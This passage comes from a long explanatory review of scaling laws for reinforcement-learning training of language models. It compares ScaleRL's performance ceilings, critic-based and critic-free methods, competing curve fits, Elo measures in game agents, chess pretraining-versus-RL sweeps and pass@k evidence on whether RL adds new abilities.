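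How the loss averages over tokens and scales advantages also mattered little for the ceiling. The effect of problem selection is less clear. ScaleRL ignores groups of rollouts with identical rewards, and it permanently drops a problem once the model has solved it in at least 90% of attempts. Both rules raised the estimated ceiling in short tests. But removing the first rule from the full recipe did not noticeably lower the ceiling, and the slides list the second as an efficiency gain.

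Approaching the ceiling faster can still save a lot of money. In the longer tests, ScaleRL had an exponent of 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO. If both had the same midpoint, DAPO would need about 16% more compute than CISPO to reach 90% of the total gain and about 36% more to reach 99%.

### Why the ablations seem to disagree

An ablation changes one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Khatri and colleagues ran ablations in two ways, and the results seem to contradict each other. In the short tests, they added one improvement at a time to a basic recipe, and the 32-bit fix raised the ceiling by 9 points. In the 16,000-hour tests, they removed one improvement at a time from ScaleRL, and the ceiling hardly moved whichever one they removed. It stayed within the 0.02 margin when they removed the 32-bit fix or replaced CISPO with DAPO.

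The results are compatible if several parts of the recipe protect against the same problem. The 32-bit fix makes the probability ratios more accurate, and CISPO makes training less sensitive to errors in them. These errors harm training when a recipe has neither part, but a recipe with both still has some protection after one is removed. The later tests therefore show that ScaleRL can do without any single part, but not that it can do without several at once.

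The length of the runs probably matters too. The basic recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, as truncated rollouts rose above 10% and left fewer usable rollouts in each batch. Some of the low ceilings in the short tests may therefore come from runs that were about to fail. An improvement that keeps a run stable would then look like one that raises the ceiling. The distinction may not matter much to a developer planning a very long run, since an unstable recipe can't use a large budget in either case.

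Khatri and colleagues recommend keeping the parts that look redundant, because they may matter elsewhere. For example, the 32-bit fix made little difference to ScaleRL on the 8B model, but it improved results on Scout.

### When a critic saves compute

ScaleRL does not use a learned critic. A critic reduces noise, but it needs compute of its own and can make wrong predictions. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) studied when using one is worthwhile. They work mainly at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They did more than 1,200 training runs, but only 96 of those runs used language models. The rest used small networks on two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a jointed figure run.

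They compared GRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a critic alongside the model. Both methods estimate the direction in which a small change would improve the model most. More rollouts per update make the estimate less noisy, but they don't correct a systematic error, and an inaccurate critic can introduce one. Wei and colleagues approximate the expected match between the estimated and the true direction as

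$$\text{match} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of rollouts per update, $\nu$ measures the noise, and $c$ is the best match the method could reach with unlimited rollouts. A perfect match is 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $c$ is 0.8 and $\nu$ is 100 with a critic, while $c$ is 1 and $\nu$ is 1,000 without one. Using a critic is then better with 100 rollouts per update (0.57 versus 0.30) but worse with 10,000 (0.80 versus 0.95). The two methods are equal at 1,500 rollouts per update.

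The training runs mostly followed this pattern. On maths problems, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 rollouts per update, but with 1,024 or more, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal, over up to 64 turns. On these tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 rollouts per update, and the methods tied at 2,048.

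The savings depended on the budget in the same way. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 rollouts per update, GRPO needed 18% to 29% less compute than PPO to match it. PPO's critic helped most when compute was scarce, which favours a follower more than a frontier developer. This also qualifies the view that methods with critics do worse than GRPO-style methods for language models.

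Longer tasks may change this. In the pendulum task, GRPO needed 4 rollouts per update to overtake the version of PPO that relied most on its critic when episodes lasted 5 actions, 256 when they lasted 25, and 65,536 when they lasted 200. Longer episodes make the estimate noisier because one final score covers more actions. If language models behave similarly, frontier developers may want critics for very long tasks even with large batches. The language-model runs don't show whether they do, because the maths and terminal experiments differed in much more than length.

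The terminal results also come from a single training run for each setting. And the critics received the hidden tests for the terminal tasks and reference solutions for the maths problems. A critic that learns only from pass-or-fail scores has less information and might save less.

### What the ceiling applies to

A ceiling of 0.61 or 0.645 applies to one model trained with one recipe on one set of problems, not to RL in general, and Scout's ceiling is higher. The ceiling also doesn't explain why progress stops. The remaining failures may be on problems that are beyond the model's ability or that need more reasoning than the length limit allows. The model may also have little left to learn from problems it has already gone through many times.

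The study can't separate these explanations, because nearly all the runs used the same problems. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) similarly criticises the study for giving no information on the effect of different data, and predicts that a shortage of harder problems will hold back open research as base models improve. Only one run varied the subject matter, by combining maths and programming. Its ceiling for maths was 0.595, within the margin of error of the maths-only run, and its programming score followed the same kind of curve, with a ceiling of 0.615.

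The curve also describes performance on problems much like those in training. Scores on the 2024 AIME rose too, so some of the improvement carried over to a separate test. But in runs with smaller batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving early while the score on held-out Polaris problems kept rising. So the held-out curve can overstate how much additional RL compute improves general ability. It may also leave out gains that appear only on other kinds of tasks.

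Interconnects describes the fits as mainly a way to choose between recipes for a given base model. Pretraining laws forecast how well a model will predict text, which is a broader measure than accuracy on a bounded set of maths problems.

Within those limits, a ceiling of 0.645 means that the failure rate per attempt on these problems stops falling at 35.5%. The ceiling is too far below 100% for a flat score to hide a large drop in errors, as it can near the top of a test.

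These experiments do not show whether RL on long tasks with tools has similar ceilings. Khatri and colleagues leave such training to future work, and the terminal runs by Wei and colleagues ended after 200 updates.

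## Tests of which curve holds beyond the range it was fitted on

Khatri and colleagues could estimate ceilings because their runs had made most of their gains before the point where extrapolation began. Most RL runs stop earlier on the curve, where a log-linear law often fits the scores as well as a sigmoidal one. The choice of law matters to a developer considering a tenfold larger budget, which may add almost nothing if the curve has a ceiling. Developers can tell which forecast was better only from scores beyond the fitted range.

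### Why the two curves look alike at first

In the earlier example of a run with a starting score of 0.30 and a ceiling of 0.60, the score rises from 0.36 to 0.54 between half and twice the midpoint compute. A straight line through those two points, plotted against the logarithm of compute, stays within about half a percentage point of the S-curve between them, which is less than the noise in many tests. But at 4 times the midpoint, the line gives 0.63 and the S-curve gives 0.58. At 8 times, the line gives 0.72 and the S-curve gives 0.595.

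Runs that stop well before the midpoint have a worse problem. When $C$ is much smaller than $C_{\text{mid}}$, the sigmoidal law reduces to

$$R - R_0 \approx (A - R_0)\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^B$$

Early in a run, the effects of a higher ceiling and a later midpoint cancel out. Suppose one run has a ceiling of 0.60, and a second has a ceiling of 0.90 and a midpoint 1.41 times as late. Until the first run is halfway to its midpoint, their scores never differ by more than 0.7 points. A fitting program will still return a ceiling from these early scores, but small measurement errors can determine its value.

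### Forecasting the rest of a run

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* tests both curves on two runs of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters. One run used 48,000 maths problems, and the other added 5,000 programming problems. Each step generated 8,192 rollouts. The researchers fitted both curves to the scores up to step 200, then continued training to step 350. Rollouts grew longer during training, so this 75% increase in steps nearly doubled the total GPU-hours.

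Up to step 200, the sigmoid and the straight line were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, the maths-only run followed the straight line more closely. The maths-and-code run flattened, and the sigmoid gave better forecasts for the maths tests MATH500 and AIME, the planning test ACPBench and the average score. The straight line overpredicted more as compute increased.

The second result is stronger evidence than the first, because the two laws made clearly different forecasts only for the maths-and-code run. For that run, the published fits to training steps give a forecast average at step 350 that is about 4 points higher under the straight line than under the sigmoid. On AIME 2024 alone, the straight line forecasts about 55% and the sigmoid about 46%. For the maths-only run, the two forecast averages are less than half a point apart, and the forecasts differ by no more than about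 3 points on any single test, so noise could easily determine which curve comes closer.

By step 200, the maths-and-code run's AIME 2024 score had risen from 14.3% to 46.2%, while the maths-only run had reached 33.1%. The maths-only run's fitted ceiling on this test was 36% to 38%, well below the other run's score. So a modest change in the training problems seems to have raised the level at which scores flatten, though there was only one run of each kind. Khatri and colleagues had little opportunity to test for this effect.

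Forecasts were less reliable outside mathematics. Scores on programming and planning tests moved more erratically, and single tests were noisier than the average of all five. The fits for LiveCodeBench, a programming test, show that some of the fitted ceilings mean little. For the maths-only run, the ceiling was 100% and the midpoint was at about 20,000 steps, a hundred times as many as the fitted data covered. For the maths-and-code run, the ceiling was 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in steps, though the scores were the same.

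Doubling compute is also a short extrapolation. A developer planning a tenfold increase would rely on a part of the curve that neither run reached.

### A model of learning that gives both curves

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also gives a mathematical reason why both laws fit. In its simplified account, a language model solves a problem by choosing a strategy, such as simplifying an equation or searching through every case, from a fixed library and then carrying it out. RL makes the strategies that earn rewards more likely.

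Let $u$ be the probability of choosing a strategy that works on the training problem. If the penalty for drifting from the original model is very small, then

$$\frac{du}{dC} \approx K\,[u(1-u)]^2$$

where $K$ is a constant. One factor of $u(1-u)$ appears because the model learns from the contrast between successes and failures, and there is little contrast when either is rare. The other appears because RL shifts the log-odds of each strategy, and a given shift changes a probability very little when it is already near 0 or 1. Progress is therefore fastest at $u = 0.5$. It is about 8 times slower at 0.1 or 0.9, and about 640 times slower at 0.99.

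A straight line and the sigmoidal law both approximate the solution over a limited range of $u$, though neither is exact, and the error shrinks with the square of the range's width. The paper's main text gives error bounds below 1% when $u$ changes by up to 30 points, but an appendix example with a change of that size gives looser bounds of 4.9 points for the sigmoid and 1.75 points for the line.

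The derivation needs strong assumptions:

- The model trains on a single problem.
- All the strategies that work are equally likely at the start, and so are all those that fail.
- The model no longer gets better at carrying out a strategy, so only its choice of strategy improves.
- What it learns about choosing strategies also helps on the test problems.
- Training time can stand in for compute, although real rollouts change in length.

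The third assumption imposes a ceiling, because the score can't rise further once the model always chooses a strategy that training favours. In a real run, RL might also improve how well the model executes its strategies, or lead it to new ones. So although the derivation explains why two different curves can fit the same data, it can't show whether a real run has a ceiling or where that ceiling is.

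There is some evidence that RL changes which strategies a model chooses. The researchers compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after the maths-only training, using another language model to classify the methods. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the answers after RL used a method that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers. Those methods may have been rare beforehand rather than new, as they would have to be if the model's library of methods is fixed, but 16 samples per question are too few to tell.

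### Falling failure rates and model size

A third curve is possible, in which each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed fraction of the remaining failures. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* fits this kind of power law to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers trained 63 models on more than 50,000 maths problems with GRPO and tested them on 500 held-out problems. If $L$ is the share of problems a model fails and $N$ is its number of parameters, the law is

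$$L \propto C^{-k(N)}, \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

The exponent $k$ measures how quickly failures fall. It rises with model size but approaches a limit, $K_{\max}$. One set of fits for models without instruction tuning gave $K_{\max} = 0.135$ and $N_0 = 13.1$ billion, which imply the following:

| Model size | Failures removed by a tenfold increase in RL compute | Increase needed to halve failures |
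|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10% | about 2.5 million times |
| 14 billion | 15% | about 21,000 times |
| 32 billion | 20% | about 1,400 times |
| 72 billion | 23% | about 430 times |
| Limit for very large models | 27% | about 170 times |

The last column extrapolates far beyond the data to show how slow the measured rates are, and should not be read as a forecast. Larger models got more from each increase in RL compute, but going from 32 to 72 billion parameters helped much less than going from 7 to 32 billion. Larger models also use more compute per step, so at the same total compute, the 32-billion-parameter model could train for more steps, which put it ahead of the largest model early on.

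*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* lists this study among those that use a log-linear law for the score. But the study fits a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate against the logarithm of compute, which gives a different long-run forecast. In the next example, all three curves start at 50% and reach 61.5% after the first tenfold increase in compute. The S-curve has a ceiling of 65%, and each further tenfold increase closes the same fraction of the remaining gap.

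| RL compute | Log-linear score | Power law in failures | S-curve near its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 61.5% | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| 100 | 73.0% | 70.4% | 64.2% |
| 1,000 | 84.5% | 77.2% | 64.8% |

Under the power law, each tenfold increase in budget adds fewer points than the last, but the score has no ceiling below 100%. A developer with a thousand times the budget would be 27 points ahead under the power law and 15 points ahead under the S-curve. Most of the 15 points would come from the first tenfold increase.

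The power law passed two tests. Fits to models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn, and fits to early training predicted later scores in the same run. The Llama 3 family, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, followed the same kind of curve but with lower exponents, with $K_{\max}$ between 0.074 and 0.089 for compute. How fast failures fall therefore depends on the model family as well as model size.

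The fits explained more than 99% of the variation in the data, but this doesn't rule out a ceiling. An appendix to the same study fits an S-shaped curve in which some failures remain however long the training lasts. When fitted to only the first 30% of each run, this curve also matched the rest closely. However, the early data already included the bend, because the curve's midpoints came after about 3,600 to 5,900 problems, well within the first 30% of a pass through 50,000. The researchers present this curve as an alternative for future work, because several of its parameters remain poorly determined.

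### Training repeatedly on the same problems

If RL scores flatten because the model has seen every problem too often, developers could avoid the ceiling by collecting more problems. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* tests how much repetition hurts. The researchers kept the total amount of training data fixed while using fewer distinct problems and repeating each one more often. For example, a run could use 50,000 problems once or 2,000 problems 25 times.

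Repeating the problems up to 25 times did no significant harm. At 100 repetitions, the models overfitted: they improved on the training problems but got worse on new ones. Khatri and colleagues' longest run went through its problems about 18 times, so repetition alone may not explain why its performance flattened, though the comparison is loose because that run was far longer. The experiment shows that a few thousand problems can replace a larger set in a short run, but not that a fixed set can support ever longer runs.

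This makes it somewhat easier for a follower to run RL on few problems, but a model that has mastered the problems it has still needs harder ones.

### Scores, returns and odds of winning

The choice of test can change the curve as much as the choice of scaling law. In the same Qwen2.5 runs, training on mathematics reduced failures on four other maths tests, including AIME. Scores for programming and science hardly changed, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A developer could therefore see steady returns from an RL budget on one test and none on another.

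Experiments with game-playing agents show how much the unit of measurement matters. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind to play Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a survival game with dungeons. They compared the usual measure of progress, mean return (the average total reward per game), with Elo, a rating system from chess.

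These are single-player games, so Zheng and colleagues created contests between agents. Every agent played the same reserved levels, and the agent with the higher return on a level won it. A tie counted as half a win for each. They then chose the Elo scores to match the win rates between all pairs, with a random player at zero.

Straight lines fitted to results from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ operations rose by about 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in training compute. On the usual Elo scale, a player with a lead of $d$ points has odds of $10^{d/400}$ to 1 of winning. An agent therefore had odds of about 4 to 1 in Starpilot and 3.6 to 1 in Craftax against one trained with a tenth of the compute, or win rates of 80% and 78%. If the lines continued, a hundredfold increase would give odds of about 16 to 1 and 13 to 1.

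Mean return did not extrapolate well. In Starpilot, a straight line fitted the early returns but gave poor forecasts, and in Craftax it did not fit even the early returns. Game designers choose how much reward each event earns, so equal gains in skill need not produce equal gains in return.

A straight line in Elo can look like an S-curve in another unit. Against a fixed opponent, the win rate implied by these lines is

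$$W(C) = \frac{1}{1 + (C_0/C)^{d/400}}$$

where $C_0$ is the compute at which the two agents are equal and $d$ is the Elo gain per tenfold increase. This is the sigmoidal law with a starting score of 0, a ceiling of 1 and an exponent of about 0.6. The win rate would go from 50% to 80% to 94% in Starpilot, so its gains would shrink while Elo kept rising at the same pace. Such flattening would come entirely from the limit on a win rate, unlike Khatri and colleagues' ceiling of 0.645.

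Elo has its own weakness as a measure of value because it ignores the margin of victory. An agent that beats another by one point on every level wins every contest, just as it would if it scored twice as much. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Elo gives little information about absolute performance. Absolute performance did improve a lot in Craftax, where the largest run reached 54.0% on the benchmark, compared with a previous best of 20.6%. However, that run used 135 billion frames of play, while the previous best used 4 billion.

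The Elo forecasts also became less accurate at larger scales. At $10^{18}$ operations, they were about 41 points too high in Starpilot and 45 points too low in Craftax. At $10^{19}$, they were about 80 points too high in both games. For agents of the predicted model size at each scale, the last tenfold increase in compute added about 210 points in Starpilot but only 123 in Craftax, which corresponds to odds of 2 to 1 instead of 3.6 to 1. This could be the start of flattening, or the researchers' forecasts of the best model size and training settings could have been wrong at that scale, since they tried only one configuration per game.

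### Why the game results may not carry over

A smooth overall trend can contain reversals. In Craftax, a larger model beat a smaller one at $10^{14}$ operations, lost to it at $3 \times 10^{14}$ and beat it again at $10^{15}$. Zheng and colleagues suspect the game's design caused this. The agents first learned to fight enemies, then learned to enter the dungeon and stopped fighting, because the first dungeon door is open whether or not they fight. They could reuse capacity for the new skill, so extra capacity was less useful than the extra practice a smaller model gets for the same compute. The researchers warn that a single scaling law may not hold across all RL environments.

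Language models differ from these agents in ways that affect the curve. The agents started untrained, while a language model begins RL with skills from pretraining that RL can make more reliable. The games also generate new levels automatically and give rewards during play, whereas the maths runs used a fixed set of problems and a score for the final answer.

The Elo lines also show results for the best model size at each budget, so the agents grew as compute increased. Khatri and colleagues' ceilings apply to one model trained for longer. Elo could therefore keep rising steadily even if each model has a ceiling, because a developer could move to a larger model.

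Elo would also add little to pass rates on maths problems scored right or wrong, because two models tie whenever both succeed or both fail. Elo could be more useful for open-ended tasks where one result can be better than another, such as writing faster code, but these experiments did not include language models.

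## Sweeps that vary pretraining and RL together

A developer whose model has reached its ceiling can start again from a better one. Khatri and colleagues' larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute, but they compared only those two. To measure how far the starting model limits what RL can achieve, researchers need to train many models with different amounts of both pretraining and RL. This would cost far too much with large language models, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses small models that play chess. In these experiments, better pretraining raised both the score a model reached with a given amount of RL and the gain from each further tenfold increase in RL. The best share of compute to use for RL grew with total compute.

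### The chess experiments

The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models on chess puzzles with worked reasoning that listed several possible continuations in chess notation before giving the best one. In the RL stage, a model had to find every move in a puzzle's only correct solution, with the opponent's replies supplied. Any wrong move reduced the reward to zero.

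The RL sweep used models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters and gave each size 8 to 11 different amounts of pretraining, for 36 combinations in all. Each run lasted 1,000 to 5,000 steps of 2,048 rollouts.

Such a sweep is practical in chess because very small models can already play the game to some extent, and a chess program can evaluate every move exactly. But all the pretraining data was about the task, unlike most web text. The researchers warn against treating their numbers as predictions for language models.

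### How pretraining changes the returns to RL

Most of the runs ended while the score was still climbing, which is too early to estimate a ceiling. The researchers therefore fitted a log-linear law to each run and looked for properties of the pretrained model that predicted its level and slope. This gave a joint law:

$$R = f(L_{\text{pt}}) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

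$R$ is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens. $L_{\text{pt}}$ is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it hasn't seen. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference budget of $10^{20}$ operations. $f$ gives the score after that much RL, and $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

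Models with a lower loss almost always scored higher after RL. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.99 at the reference budget. The fitted equation gives a score of about 24% at a loss of 0.50 and about 43% at a loss of 0.45. The fitted loss levels off at about 0.41 regardless of the amount of pretraining, because human moves are never fully predictable. At that loss, $f$ is about 68%.

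The slope depended mainly on the amount of pretraining data, and its correlation with $\log T$ was 0.84. In four refits of the law, each leaving out one model size, ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the gain from a tenfold increase in RL compute, while ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points. A developer with a better-pretrained model therefore starts ahead and gains more from the same proportional increase in RL compute.

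The law's typical error was 1.9 points on runs left out of the fit, or 1.0 if the researchers supplied the measured loss. Its predictions for larger models were worse. When the researchers fitted the law without any of the 680-million-parameter runs, its typical error on those runs was 4.8 points.

They also tested the pattern on a language model with 1 billion parameters, which they pretrained mostly on mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens, fine-tuned each on worked solutions and then trained it with RL on about 25,000 maths problems. Checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher after RL, and the slope again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the token count. This extends the result beyond chess, but they tested only one model size, so it's unknown from this test whether the effect of model size also carries over.

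### Why the straight line must end

The joint law has no ceiling for RL. Suppose a model scores 40% after $10^{20}$ operations of RL and gains 10 points from each tenfold increase. Its predicted score would reach 80% at $10^{24}$ operations, which is less than the pretraining budget that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek's base model, and would exceed 100%, which is impossible, above $10^{26}$. The chess runs used no more than about $10^{20}$ operations of RL, so a forecast for a frontier developer would have to extrapolate several orders of magnitude beyond the measured range.

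The researchers derive their straight line as a local approximation to the sigmoidal law. In the notation used earlier for that law, its slope is

$$\frac{dR}{d\log_{10} C} = 2.3\,B\,\frac{(R - R_0)(A - R)}{A - R_0}$$

The slope shrinks to zero as the score approaches the ceiling, $A$. In the earlier example of a run that starts at 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.60, the slope at the midpoint is about 35 points per tenfold increase. When the score reaches 0.58, the slope is about 9 points.

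The chess results show this bending directly. On the easiest puzzles, the 200- and 680-million-parameter models soon came close to the maximum score, and their fitted slopes were low. The researchers could estimate ceilings only for the ten runs with 20 million parameters, because runs at the other sizes were too short. These ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% on all but the hardest puzzles, and pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation. If these estimates are right, the weakest of these models could not match the best one's ceiling even with unlimited RL. Estimating ceilings for the larger models would have required about ten times as much RL compute per run.

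### How to split a training budget

With a fixed total budget, more RL means less pretraining. For each budget, the researchers looked for the combination with the highest score. In the measured runs of the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute in the best combination rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. The researchers then used the joint law to search many combinations they had not trained. In that search, the best RL share rose from about 20%, at the point where the 50-million-parameter model first became the best choice, to about 28% for the 680-million-parameter model.

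The general rule is to move compute into RL until the last unit earns the same in both stages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tenfold increase in pretraining adds 20 points and a tenfold increase in RL adds 5. With 100 units of compute to divide:

| Units spent on RL | Gain per extra unit of RL | Gain per extra unit of pretraining | Score compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43 points | 0.09 points | −1.5 points |
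| 20 | 0.11 points | 0.11 points | 0 |
| 30 | 0.07 points | 0.12 points | −0.3 points |
| 50 | 0.04 points | 0.17 points | −2.1 points |

If a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds $a$ points and a tenfold increase in RL compute adds $b$ points, the best RL share of compute is $b/(a+b)$, which is 20% here. The score changes little near the best split, as the chess researchers also found in their fitted law, so the difference between 20% and 28% matters less than the upward trend.

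This rule complicates the argument that RL is a poor use of compute at scale. In the example, RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to add the 20 points that pretraining adds with a tenfold increase. A fifth of the budget should still go to RL, because the first tenfold increases take little compute. At the best split, an extra unit of compute adds the same number of points in either stage, so whether RL is the worse use of that unit depends on how much compute the developer already devotes to RL.

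The rule can also be applied roughly to the chess results, ignoring the compute for fine-tuning. A best RL share of 20% implies that tenfold more RL adds a quarter as much as tenfold more pretraining, and a share of 28% implies about two fifths as much. RL therefore added less per tenfold increase throughout, but the gap narrowed as budgets grew. An equal split, such as the one xAI appeared to claim for Grok 4, would be best only if a tenfold increase added as much in RL as in pretraining, and in the chess results it added much less.

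The trend may not continue at larger budgets. In the fitted law, the benefit of a lower loss can level off but the gain from RL cannot, so the law would favour RL too much at budgets far beyond the data. It also doesn't account for running out of suitable problems.

The researchers counted compute in operations, but developers pay for GPU time, which generation uses inefficiently, so each RL operation costs more. If the gains from both stages are linear in the logarithm of compute, a higher price per operation shifts the RL line sideways without changing its slope. The best share of spending on RL is therefore still $b/(a+b)$, although that money buys fewer operations.

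Both the rule and the sweep assume that pretraining ends before RL begins. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* tests mixing them instead. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch to solve reasoning puzzles. Some runs used general text, worked solutions and RL rollouts in sequence. Others blended the worked solutions into the last part of pretraining and into RL. For the same total compute, the blended runs reached higher pass@1 and pass@16. The model was tiny, but the result suggests that part of the trade-off between the stages comes from keeping them separate.

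### Whether RL adds abilities or reliability

RL might only make a model better at using what it learned in pretraining, which would limit what RL can add. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is true of current methods. They used pass@k to compare models before and after RL, allowing up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. If RL had taught a model to solve new problems, the RL-trained version should have stayed ahead however many attempts both versions got.

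Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL, testing the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on mathematics and other models on programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them on every test as the number of attempts rose. On Minerva, a maths test, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9% at 128 attempts. During training, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell, so RL was making the model more reliable on some problems while it stopped solving others altogether.

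A model given many attempts can also reach a correct answer by guessing. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to AIME problems that the model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Of the six problems they could judge, the original model had at least one sound solution to five, and the RL-trained model to four. Guessing doesn't explain the result on those problems, but the sample is very small.

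*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, *ProRL* reports that prolonged RL widens the range of problems a model can solve, and that the gains are generally largest on problems the original model rarely solved.

The choice of test may explain much of the disagreement. Before any RL, Qwen3-14B-Base solves 97.8% of the problems in MATH500 at least once in 1,024 attempts. RL can raise that figure by at most 2.2 points but can easily lower it, so tests like this can detect RL narrowing what a model can do but can barely detect RL expanding it.

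### What RL did to the chess models' moves

Researchers can study the chess models more closely because they can calculate the probability of every legal move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, RL raised pass@1 at every model size. Pass@16 rose for the 20-million-parameter model but stayed nearly flat for the larger ones, and in some cases fell slightly. More pretraining could raise the larger models' pass@16 further than the same compute spent on RL. These results agree with those of Yue and colleagues.

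RL had a more mixed effect on the probabilities of individual moves. The researchers tracked these probabilities in a 50-million-parameter model over 750 steps of RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, which the researchers call tail discovery. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. These losses can cancel the gains from tail discovery, which would explain why pass@16 stayed flat.

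The researchers also tested whether RL had only sharpened the model's existing probabilities by a uniform amount. If so, raising all the pre-RL probabilities to the same power and rescaling them should give the post-RL ones. The best single power closed only 17% of the overall gap between the two sets, so RL also changed the probabilities in other ways.

Tail discovery is still weaker evidence of new ability than its name suggests. In 16 attempts, a model has a better than even chance of finding a move with a probability of just under 5%, so it could already find that move before RL. The effect can be larger over a whole puzzle, because the model must get every move right. If a solution has three moves and each has a 5% chance, the model solves the puzzle about once in 8,000 attempts. If RL raises each chance to 50%, the model solves it about once in eight attempts. Most people would call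 that a new ability, even though the model could already find each move.

After RL, the models' reasoning covered more alternatives and better candidate moves, but its maximum depth hardly changed, and they still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves. The models were small and the runs fairly short, so longer training might have changed this.

### Mixed results with 1,024 attempts

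*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* measures the pass@1024 of Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 before and after RL on mathematics. BoxNet, a planning task in which the model must move coloured boxes to their targets, was not part of the training.

| Model and test | Pass@1 before and after RL | Pass@1024 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
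| Qwen3, AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| Gemma 3, AIME 2025 | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| Qwen3, BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
| Gemma 3, BoxNet | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

Pass@1024 fell in seven of the nine maths comparisons, which include a second Qwen3 run that added programming problems. Both exceptions were Qwen3 runs on AIME 2025. On BoxNet, pass@1024 rose in every comparison, reaching 67% in the Qwen3 run with programming problems.

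The changes in the maths scores are too small to be strong evidence, and neither is statistically significant. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so the fall from 90.0% to 83.3% represents two problems. The original model had solved one of them in three of its 1,024 attempts and the other in one. The rise on AIME 2025 also comes from two problems.

The BoxNet gains are larger, and guessing is unlikely to explain them because the model has to produce a complete plan. On one puzzle, Gemma 3 failed all 1,024 attempts before RL and succeeded in 749 afterwards. Its original success rate was therefore probably below 0.3%, which would mean RL raised it at least 250-fold. In the one pair of attempts at this puzzle that the researchers examined, the original model's plan delivered one of the three boxes, while the later plan delivered all of them. RL may therefore have taught the model to finish the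 task rather than to plan in a new way.

After RL on mathematics and programming, Qwen3 solved 12 CodeContests programming problems that it had never solved before, but it no longer solved 22 others. Before RL, it had solved one of those 22 in 375 of 1,024 attempts by sorting the inputs first, but afterward every program it wrote for that problem was too slow. Chance can't explain this loss, because the original model succeeded more than a third of the time.

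A problem's contribution to pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the chance of success in one attempt. If RL raises $p$ from 0.01% to 1%, the problem's contribution to pass@1 rises by less than one percentage point, but the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to almost 100%. Pass@1024 therefore depends mostly on problems that the model solves about once in a thousand tries. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* proves that, in its simplified account, RL can raise or lower pass@1024 by changing how often a model chooses strategies it already has. A rise or fall in pass@1024 therefore doesn't prove whether RL can create new strategies.

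### What each reading implies for a very large budget

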